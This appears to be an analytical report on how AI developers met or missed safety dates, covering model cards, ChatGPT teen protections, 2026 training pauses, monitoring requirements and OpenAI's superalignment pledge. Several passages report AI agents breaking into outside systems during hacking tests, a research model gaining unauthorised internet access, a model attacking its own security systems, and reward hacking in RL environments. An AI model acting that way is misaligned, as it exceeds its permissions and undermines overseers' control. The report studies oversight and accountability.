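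In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that they objected to the delay, to the lack of detail on outside tests in a six-page card, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether AISI had taken part. They asked Google to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and give the exact dates of their tests. Google replied, 157 days after the release, that it was keeping its commitments, that AISI and other outsiders had tested its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

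Google's defence is technically strong, since the Seoul text set no deadline for these reports. But the lawmakers' definition is better for measuring lateness, because people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it. It also stops a company from choosing a label that postpones its own deadline. OpenAI used a different label in 2025, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". It had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release.

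In its April card, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous abilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, it had removed this sentence from the card's introduction. Google may have decided to publish such reports elsewhere, but anyone tracking its promises would need a copy of the April version to know about this one.

### Why the slip is zero, and what to record

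A company that shortens its tests to fit a fixed launch date still finishes on time, so the slip is zero. Suppose the company planned 15 days of testing, but the engineers deliver the model ten days late and the release date stays the same. The testers now have five days. The cut shows up in the ratio of actual to planned testing days, which is 5/15, or 0.33.

A scorer could record four things for each release:

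| What to record | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Planned and actual days of testing | About 7 actual days for the framework's tests, plan unknown | Both unknown |
| Tests dropped | None known | None known |
| Tests finished after release | Outside red-teaming, more than 5 weeks after | None known |
| Days from release to report | More than 5 weeks | 22 for the card, up to 94 for the technical report |

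The gaps are mostly in the first two rows, where only the company has the information. It would have to write down the planned days and the list of tests before it receives the model, because afterwards it could present whatever it did as the plan. Counting only days would make automation look like a cut in testing, so the list should include the amount of work, such as the number of attempts at each test or the hours of expert time. A company that replaced ten days of manual red-teaming with two days of automated attacks could then show that it had not reduced its testing.

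*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard report on AI tests, with a timeline from running a test to releasing its results and a record of who saw them at each stage. Developers would also state whether they had tested a different version from the one they released. Current reports can leave this out. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card. Small changes probably matter little, but readers can't judge that unless developers disclose them.

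Employees often use a model before the public does, so the choice of release date affects whether its safety tests count as on time. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after broad use inside the company, while Meta said outside testers finished their work on its Muse Spark model before such use. OpenAI also wrote that internal use becomes a risk of its own once models are highly capable at hacking, since a model could try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. For such models, a scorer should count days from the start of broad internal use as well as from the public launch. The outside tests of GPT-5.5 would count as late by the first date and on time by the second.

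## OpenAI's dates for parental controls, age prediction and adult content in ChatGPT

Anyone with a ChatGPT account can check the settings for a promised control, whereas outsiders can seldom see whether a company cut its safety tests to fit a release date. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls, a system that estimates users' ages, and a mode that would let adults have erotic conversations. It delivered the parental controls three days early. It released age prediction about four months after announcing it and never set a firm date for it. It postponed the adult mode twice and then shelved it.

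### Parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025). On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to share its plans sooner than intended, and promised parental controls "soon".

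A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said parents would have the controls "within the next month", which meant by 2 October. On 16 September, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it brought the target forward to the end of September and promised to add a way to block ChatGPT at certain hours. OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September, using 27 of the 30 days it had first allowed, an overrun ratio of 0.90. But it had started the work earlier in the year, so the ratio is weak evidence of how well OpenAI forecasts a project from the beginning.

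The features listed in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) were close to what OpenAI had promised. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, turn off ChatGPT's memory and receive an alert if their child seemed to be in acute distress. They could also turn off voice mode and image generation, which OpenAI had not promised. OpenAI had written twice that parents would be able to disable chat history, but that control was not on the launch list. It's unclear when the controls reached phones. Thurrott quotes a post in which OpenAI promised them on mobile "soon", while Reuters' *OpenAI launches parental controls in ChatGPT* (2025) reported that they were on the web and mobile that day.

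Checking whether the alerts worked was much harder than checking that they existed. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, published the most detailed test in *ChatGPT for Teens*, a year after the launch. Its testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and held conversations of up to an hour with explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They received no alerts from these conversations and only four during weeks of other tests. One of the four came three hours after the first serious disclosure, and another came three days after.

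OpenAI told Common Sense Media that alerts start only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and some of the test accounts were newer than that. Others were older and still produced no alert. Clubic's *ChatGPT pour les ados* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson also said the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. The test had too few accounts to give a reliable failure rate. Still, Common Sense Media is hard to dismiss as a hostile critic, because it had helped OpenAI develop the controls and had called them "a good starting point". Its results suggest that OpenAI released the alert feature on schedule but that the alerts can miss a teenager's first crisis.

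### The 120-day plan

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI also previewed its plans for the next 120 days, a period that ended on 31 December. The plans covered help for more people in crisis, easier access to emergency services and experts, contact with trusted people, and protections for teenagers. OpenAI promised to launch "as many of these improvements as possible this year". Almost any result would meet that target, so each item has to be scored separately.

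| Item | Wording in August and September 2025 | Position on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | "Within the next month" | Launched 29 September |
| Expert council on well-being | More news during the 120 days | Unclear, but meeting by January 2026 |
| Slower "reasoning" models for sensitive conversations | "Soon" | Unclear |
| One-click access to emergency services | Planned, no date | Unclear |
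| Alerts to a trusted contact | "Considering" | Not launched |
| Network of therapists reachable through ChatGPT | "Exploring", would take time | Not launched |

OpenAI began offering the trusted-contact alerts in May 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Adults can name one person, whom OpenAI may notify if its systems and human reviewers find signs of a serious risk of self-harm. If the end of the 120 days counts as the target date, the feature was 127 days late, with an overrun ratio of 2.1. This scoring is harsh because OpenAI was only considering the feature. But a reader of the September plan could easily have expected it by the end of the year, since contact with trusted people was one of the plan's four areas.

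### Age prediction

ChatGPT users who give an age under 18 get extra protections automatically. Age prediction is mainly for teenagers who claim to be older. It classifies users using signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when they are active and the age they gave. OpenAI announced it on 16 September 2025 without giving a release date, and on 29 September wrote that it was building the system "over the coming months". It started the rollout on 20 January 2026, 126 days after the announcement. Four months is a reasonable reading of that phrase, which was too vague for anyone to show that OpenAI was late.

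By December 2025 OpenAI was testing age prediction in certain countries, according to *OpenAI aims to perfect age-prediction before launching adult mode in ChatGPT* (2026). The January launch was global except for the EU, where OpenAI promised the system "in the coming weeks" in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). It's unclear when the EU launch happened. By November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* described a special identity check for Italy, so the system had probably reached at least part of the EU.

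OpenAI gave no error rates in either document. The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, in which unnamed people said the system had "at one point" taken minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million minors mistaken for adults if all of them depended on the classifier. The real number was probably lower, because teenagers who give their true age get the protections anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the error rate at about 10% but doesn't make clear which mistakes this includes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and would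 never be completely foolproof.

The system has also wrongly put adults in the teenage version of ChatGPT, and some complained soon after the launch, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Adults can leave that version by sending a selfie, or in some cases an identity document, to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

### How the adult-content date moved

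In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults and wrote that the company was confident it could keep minors out.

| Date of statement | Launch date given | What OpenAI said about the timing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | December 2025 | Confident that it could restrict the content by age |
| December 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Launch depended on age prediction working well |
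| 6 March 2026 | None | Other products had priority |
| 25 March 2026 | None | Long-term research needed before a decision |

The statement was dated 6 March, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI's delayed 'adult mode' underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026). OpenAI later decided to shelve its plan for an adult mode, a decision reported by the Financial Times and then described by The Next Web. The mode still had no launch date on 6 September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

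Some accounts leave out the original date. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* describes the mode as due in the first quarter of 2026, which omits one postponement. OpenAI had allowed 77 days from 15 October to the original date. It shelved the plan after 161 days, when the overrun ratio was already 2.1. OpenAI has not ruled out a later launch but no longer promises one, so the goal is best counted as retired.

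OpenAI's stated reasons for delaying adult content were probably incomplete. The Journal reported that the company's council on well-being unanimously opposed the plan at a January meeting because members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access. The Journal's sources said that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the March delay. According to The Next Web, some investors also saw little to gain, and models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The launch depended on age prediction, but even a perfect age check would not have solved the filtering problem.

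### Why a working classifier was not enough

OpenAI could reasonably release age prediction in January and still hold back the adult mode, because the same error rate can be acceptable for one and too high for the other. Before the rollout, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 got the adult version of ChatGPT. A classifier that catches 88 out of 100 such teenagers is a clear improvement, even though it misses 12. But if the adult version then starts to allow erotic conversations, those 12 are worse off than before.

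OpenAI also chooses how sure it has to be of the classifier's estimate before treating someone as an adult. If it requires more certainty, it mistakes fewer minors for adults but puts more adults in the teenage version. OpenAI says it uses the teenage version when it is unsure.

In this invented example, one million users say they are adults, but 50,000 of them are minors.

| Invented setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Total errors |
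|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 (5.0%) |
| Lenient: misses 12% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 6,000 | 47,500 | 53,500 (5.4%) |
| Strict: misses 4% of minors, flags 15% of adults | 2,000 | 142,500 | 144,500 (14.5%) |

Using no classifier would produce the fewest total errors, but it is the worst option for minors. The strict setting makes almost three times as many mistakes as the lenient one but lets through a third as many minors. A single error rate, such as the 10% in The Next Web, is therefore a poor measure of whether the system is safe enough for adult content.

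The software is finished in both settings. It reads the signals, estimates the user's age and moves the account. Whether it is good enough for the adult mode depends on how many minors OpenAI is willing to let through and how many adults it is willing to inconvenience. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, wanted the system to identify teenagers without misidentifying adults, but OpenAI published no figure for either, so outsiders had no way to test whether the December condition had been met. Requiring proof of age from everyone who wanted adult content would have made the launch depend much less on the classifier, but adults would have had to share a selfie or an identity document.

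A system can also fail after it has made a correct estimate. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found that AI chatbots could estimate a user's age but did nothing when they identified a child, contrary to their own policies. Similarly, testers at Common Sense Media registered ChatGPT accounts as adults and then said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but over many days of testing it never moved the accounts to the teenage version. A user who gives their age as 13 is about as clear a case as the system will get, though the testers may have looked adult in other ways, such as the hours when they were active. A few test accounts also can't show how often this happens to real teenagers.

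This has mattered more since 18 August 2026, when OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users go into this version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. A teenager who claims to be an adult therefore gets the new protections only if the system correctly estimates that they are under 18.

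### Comparing the outcomes

OpenAI made all of these promises within about six weeks, so differences between companies can't explain why the outcomes varied. Legal pressure may explain part of it. The Raine lawsuit gave OpenAI a strong reason to deliver parental controls quickly, and it consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware while developing them. The same kind of pressure worked against the adult mode. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had listed them among the main risks to its business. Releasing a mode that advisers thought could deepen emotional dependence would have added to that risk. OpenAI had two reasons to release age prediction, protecting teenagers and opening the adult mode, but it never set a firm date for it.

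Parental controls also had a clearer test for completion. They were finished when the settings appeared, whereas adult mode had to wait until a classifier met a standard that OpenAI never published. The controls were also easier to build and began earlier, so these cases cannot separate the effects of lawsuits, clear tests and simple engineering.

Because these features were visible to the public, it was easy to establish when OpenAI had launched one, and hard for OpenAI to claim a launch that had not happened. The adult-content date still slipped, even though the press reported each delay. Visibility also did little to expose faults in the alerts and age checks, which took thousands of test prompts and specially created accounts to find.

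Adult mode was waiting for a safeguard, and delaying it kept minors away from erotic content. Counting it as late safety work would penalise OpenAI for the safer decision, so its missed date should be scored separately from that of the trusted-contact alerts, whose delay left users without a protection for months. Releasing the parental controls on time did not end the legal pressure on OpenAI. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*.

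## Training pauses and withheld models in 2026: stated and actual length

OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode partly because its age check was not good enough. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted training runs and held back whole models until they had better safeguards, usually without giving a date. A condition-bound pause ends when stated safeguards are in place, while a fixed-length pause ends on a set day.

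Most of these halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. An RL environment is a practice task together with its software and scoring. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, before RL.

| Halt | Began | What the company said about its length | Ended | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments | April | Afterwards: "roughly a month" | Spring | About a month |
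| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models meant for release | On or after 20 July | Afterwards: two weeks | By 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest RL run | On or after 20 July | Until it had tested its safeguards and had more evidence of alignment | 28 August | 10 to 39 days |
| Anthropic: riskier RL environments | Late July or August | Afterwards: "several weeks" | Mostly by 31 August | Several weeks, longer for some |
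| OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | No date | 3 September | 27 days after the first warning |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | Until confident in additional safeguards | 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No new date | No end reported | Open |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November | At least six weeks, to January | Not before January | Open |
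| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | By 30 November | No length reported | No end reported | Open |

Only the pretraining delay had a stated length before it ended, so it is the only halt in the table that can run late. Most of the halts that have ended lasted no more than six weeks, but those still in effect may last much longer.

### OpenAI's two weeks in summer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) training. The pause was over by then, so the two-week figure is a measurement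 and can't be scored as a forecast. OpenAI did not publish the first or last day, so outsiders can only place the pause between 20 July and 18 August.

The two weeks also applied to only part of what had stopped. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold, and a "significant number" of workloads were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said at the time that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

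OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The restart came 39 days after 20 July, nearly three times the two weeks it had reported for its other training. OpenAI did not say when it had originally planned to start the run, so the delay may have been shorter. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, with no end date.

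OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, for a different reason. On 7 August, it found early evidence that Astra might reach its framework's "Critical" level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the work and said it would release the model eventually. The article says this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of hacking risks. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The 27 days between the first finding and the release are the best available measure of the delay, but OpenAI had not given a release date when it slowed the work, so the real delay could be longer or shorter.

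### The September halt and its disputed date

In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet without permission, and the company halted training of its most capable models. Press reports disagree about the date. NDTV's syndicated story *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's post of 23 October, in which the company said that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause at 20 September. A halt that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days.

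The more likely explanation for the two dates is that a wire copy dropped the zero from "20", though both could be right if OpenAI stopped training 18 days after the incident. The halt lasted 11 days in either case. In an Associated Press story from the end of the month, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont wrote that OpenAI had paused training "last week", which also fits the later date.

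OpenAI said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the halt, it used teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. It also blocked internet access during the training of its most advanced models. Blocking access is probably quicker than proving that a monitoring system catches every misuse of it, which may be why 11 days were enough.

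OpenAI publicly explained the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. That delay was twice as long as the halt. A regulator relying on OpenAI's September statement in mid-October would probably have assumed that training was still paused.

The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model, on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal had reported a planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that is careful about its limits may also give up too easily when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

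Beaumont called the decision a delay, while CBS News called it a choice not to release the model. OpenAI gave no new date, so outsiders can't tell whether to score the October release as late or abandoned. Either way, a scorer should count it separately from late safety work, as with the adult mode.

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's first halt of the year came before any of these incidents. In spring 2026, it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded the model for cheating. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments "for roughly a month" and rebuilt its review process, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It flagged more than 10% of its environments during the freeze and put them back only after fixing them.

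That figure is better evidence than the length of the freeze because it shows what the staff did with the time. Anthropic also disclosed that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before it could return to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. This pause in product development lasted two months or more for many teams, probably longer than any finished halt in the table. Anthropic did not publish the criteria or say how many teams missed them.

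The summer halts followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic paused outside parties' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and stopped using its riskier RL environments "for several weeks". By 31 August, the tests were running again and most RL had resumed. Some environments were still paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until Anthropic deployed an improved detection tool, which it planned to do "soon". Like OpenAI's two weeks, "several weeks" applies only to the work that had already restarted.

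*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the two companies, noted that neither had fully paused and that each had stopped only the work it could not trust, until precautions were in place. The commentary considered Anthropic's pause of risky RL environments more significant than its pause of hacking tests, and probably much more expensive.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Depending on the exact dates, a move from November to January could be a delay of six weeks to three months. Because Amodei announced it on the last day of November, the delay had already begun.

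Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes its end harder to define. After an incident, a company has at least one known fault to repair before it restarts. A precautionary delay has no such fault to repair, and the only test Anthropic has announced for restarting is its own satisfaction.

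Anthropic did report some of the work. It moved more staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Readers can't tell from that total how many issues were serious or how many remain. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

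Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A November estimate by METR gives this some support. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 would equal about three months of progress in 2025. But the delay holds up the pretraining of one model, and Anthropic has not announced a halt to its other research, so the real loss is smaller. Amodei still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development altogether.

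### What outsiders can check

A fixed-length pause is the easier kind to time, if the company publishes the first and last days. But outsiders cannot see a training run start or stop, so they depend on the company for both dates. Even correct dates show only how long training stopped. Suppose a company promises to pause for two weeks to build a monitoring system, then restarts on day 14 with the system half finished. Neither the slip nor the overrun ratio would show this scope cut. A fixed pause can also be longer than necessary, since engineers who finish on day five would wait another nine days.

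After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the abilities of later models. Amodei had proposed 60 to 90 days, and he said that Anthropic might lengthen the period over time. The weakness is that the rule, as Lotz and Global News describe it, does not require Anthropic to obtain any particular result before the 14 days end. The wait prevents a new model from immediately improving its successors and gives testers a known period in which to work, but it does not ensure that they use it.

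A pause that ends when a condition is met has no due date, so it can't end late. Outsiders would have to check whether the company met the condition, which depends on its wording. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure whether it is "confident". The company's August requirements are much easier to check. They include monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a worrying action. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. An assessor with access to the logs could test each of these points. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. This gives a company under pressure a financial reason to monitor less, so the checks would need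 repeating after the restart.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. These demands are compatible, because a company can let the length of a halt depend on the work and still publish beforehand what the work has to achieve.

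The best reason for caution is that OpenAI halted training again 23 days after restarting its largest run on 28 August. The company had restarted the run because its new safety and security requirements were in place. It's unclear whether the research model in the September incident belonged to that run, and new requirements can't prevent every failure. Still, OpenAI had judged its environments safe enough to resume frontier training, then decided that they needed more work.

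The press reports mention no outside check of the repairs OpenAI made during its September halt, before restarting on 1 October. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as having found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a determined agent could find one. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That review was separate from the halt, so it is not evidence for or against the earlier repairs. Embedded evaluators could check such repairs if companies let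 them see the systems before a restart.

Test results from before and after a halt are more informative than the restart date. OpenAI published some for GPT-6 Astra. In one set of attempts to get around its safeguards against hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

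These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and the tests compare two models, so some of the gain may come from work done before August. A new round of attacks on Astra's safeguards was still in progress on 1 September, two days before the launch. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model so far, with particular attention to staying within its authorised scope. Four weeks later, OpenAI withheld the updated version because it fell short on staying within that scope.

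### How much a pause is worth

The value of extra time depends on how quickly safety work reduces risk, and nobody has measured this. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the problem mathematically in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Gan measures danger as the monthly probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

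In Gan's numerical scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves this danger every 2.9 months. If safety research is twice as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes half as long. In general, a pause of *m* months multiplies the danger by:

(1/2)^(*a* × *m* / 2.9)

Here *a* is the real productivity of safety research divided by Gan's figure. For halts about as long as those of 2026, the formula gives these reductions:

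| Length of pause | Research half as productive | Gan's figure | Research twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Six weeks | 15% | 28% | 48% |
| Three months | 30% | 51% | 76% |

A six-week pause with productive research reduces the danger about as much as a three-month pause at Gan's figure, so the length of a pause is a poor guide to its value unless one also knows how the research went.

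The percentages are illustrative and would be too high for the real halts, because neither company put all its computing power into safety. Gan took them from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and applied them to a future period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. The companies also spent much of their time on security repairs, which may not follow the formula. Fixing one serious known fault in a week could be worth more than months of general research, while the thousandth minor fix might be worth almost nothing.

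Gan's model also explains why a pause without safety work achieves so little. It separates the danger of running existing AI models, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause postpones the second danger, but the first keeps building up. If the company learns nothing during the pause, moving to the stronger model is as dangerous as before, and the extra months have added to the danger from its existing models.

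OpenAI's restriction of work on Astra on 7 August held back the model it was worried about but barely reduced the company's RL training as a whole. In the week after the restriction, the computing power used for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. RL on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI said the pattern was consistent with researchers switching to other models. Some of that work may have been safety research, but the published figures do not separate it out.

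Gan's comparison of rules also applies to pauses of fixed length and pauses that last until a condition is met. A rule that fixes how a company uses its computing power also fixes the dates of new models, but the remaining danger depends on how productive safety research is. A limit on danger keeps the danger constant, but the delay varies. A company that wants to promise both a limit and a date needs some assurance that its safety work will be fast enough.

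Without any safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months before a rival could overtake it, including 18 for normal development and 12 of permitted delay. The two promises are therefore compatible only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. If it is half as productive, the safety work alone takes more than 34 months and the company has to break one of its promises. The 57% is a minimum because the company also has to spend some of its computing power on development.

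A delay does less harm in this model than it may appear to, because computing power doubles every six months. A company that starts a year late can repeat its original development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The simplest plan is to do safety research first and then develop at the normal pace. If safety research is only just productive enough for the company to keep both promises under this plan, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and all of it in the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers takes 7.5 months, and they lose 4.1%. Better evidence about how fast safety research goes would therefore make a pause safer and reduce customers' losses.

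Anthropic's pretraining delay also combines a date with a condition, on a much smaller scale. The company plans to start pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. If the work goes slowly, the company can postpone again or decide that its progress is enough. Outsiders would notice a second postponement, but they probably wouldn't notice if the company lowered its standard.

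## OpenAI's four-year target for aligning superintelligence

Most of the dates covered so far were weeks or months away when a company announced them. In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years, until 5 July 2027, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team it set up for the work lasted 317 days, and OpenAI does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn the deadline since the team ended.

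### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, and OpenAI thought it could arrive this decade. Current alignment methods rely on people judging a model's answers, which they could not do reliably for a system much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team to work on the problem, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

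OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast computing power to multiply its work. To train it, the team would use AI systems to help judge tasks too hard for people to check. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI set no dates for these steps, so its first deadline was in 2027.

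OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed", but was optimistic that a focused effort could solve the problem. It gave no probability, so a failure in 2027 would be weak evidence about its calibration.

In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include providing "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". This test has an advantage over Anthropic's grading of its own Roadmap because it leaves the verdict to people outside the company. But OpenAI did not explain who belongs to that community or how many of them it had to convince. If a survey found that 55% of alignment researchers were persuaded, OpenAI and its critics could still disagree about whether it had met the test. The researchers might also have to judge a method for controlling superintelligence before any such system existed,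 using evidence from weaker models.

OpenAI added that if it could not be very confident in its solutions, it hoped its findings would help others plan. Good evidence that the problem will remain unsolved would therefore have some value, and a scorer could count the target as partly met if OpenAI produced it.

### The 20% pledge

Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to that amount. About six people familiar with its work said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team got a much smaller share through the company's normal quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets.

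The sources were anonymous for good reason. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change it. Leike supported part of the account under his own name, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

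It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke the pledge than whether the team was short of chips. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible interpretations.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year, as a share of July 2023 capacity | Broken by May 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | Yes, if the sources are right |
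| 5% a year for four years | 5% | Unclear |
| 1–2% a year for three years, most of it in the fourth | 1–2% | Probably not |

The last reading would have been much easier for OpenAI to satisfy. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year and it has promised 20% of one year's capacity at the July 2023 level. In the fourth year it has eight times as much capacity, so it could keep the whole promise with 2.5% of that year's capacity. But computing power that arrives in the fourth year is far less useful to the researchers, because early experiments show them which ideas to pursue.

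OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count alignment work done elsewhere in the company and still claim to have met the pledge by July 2027. Kahn's evidence, which covers what one team received, is strong evidence that OpenAI deprived its main project of chips, but weaker evidence about the total computing power that went to alignment.

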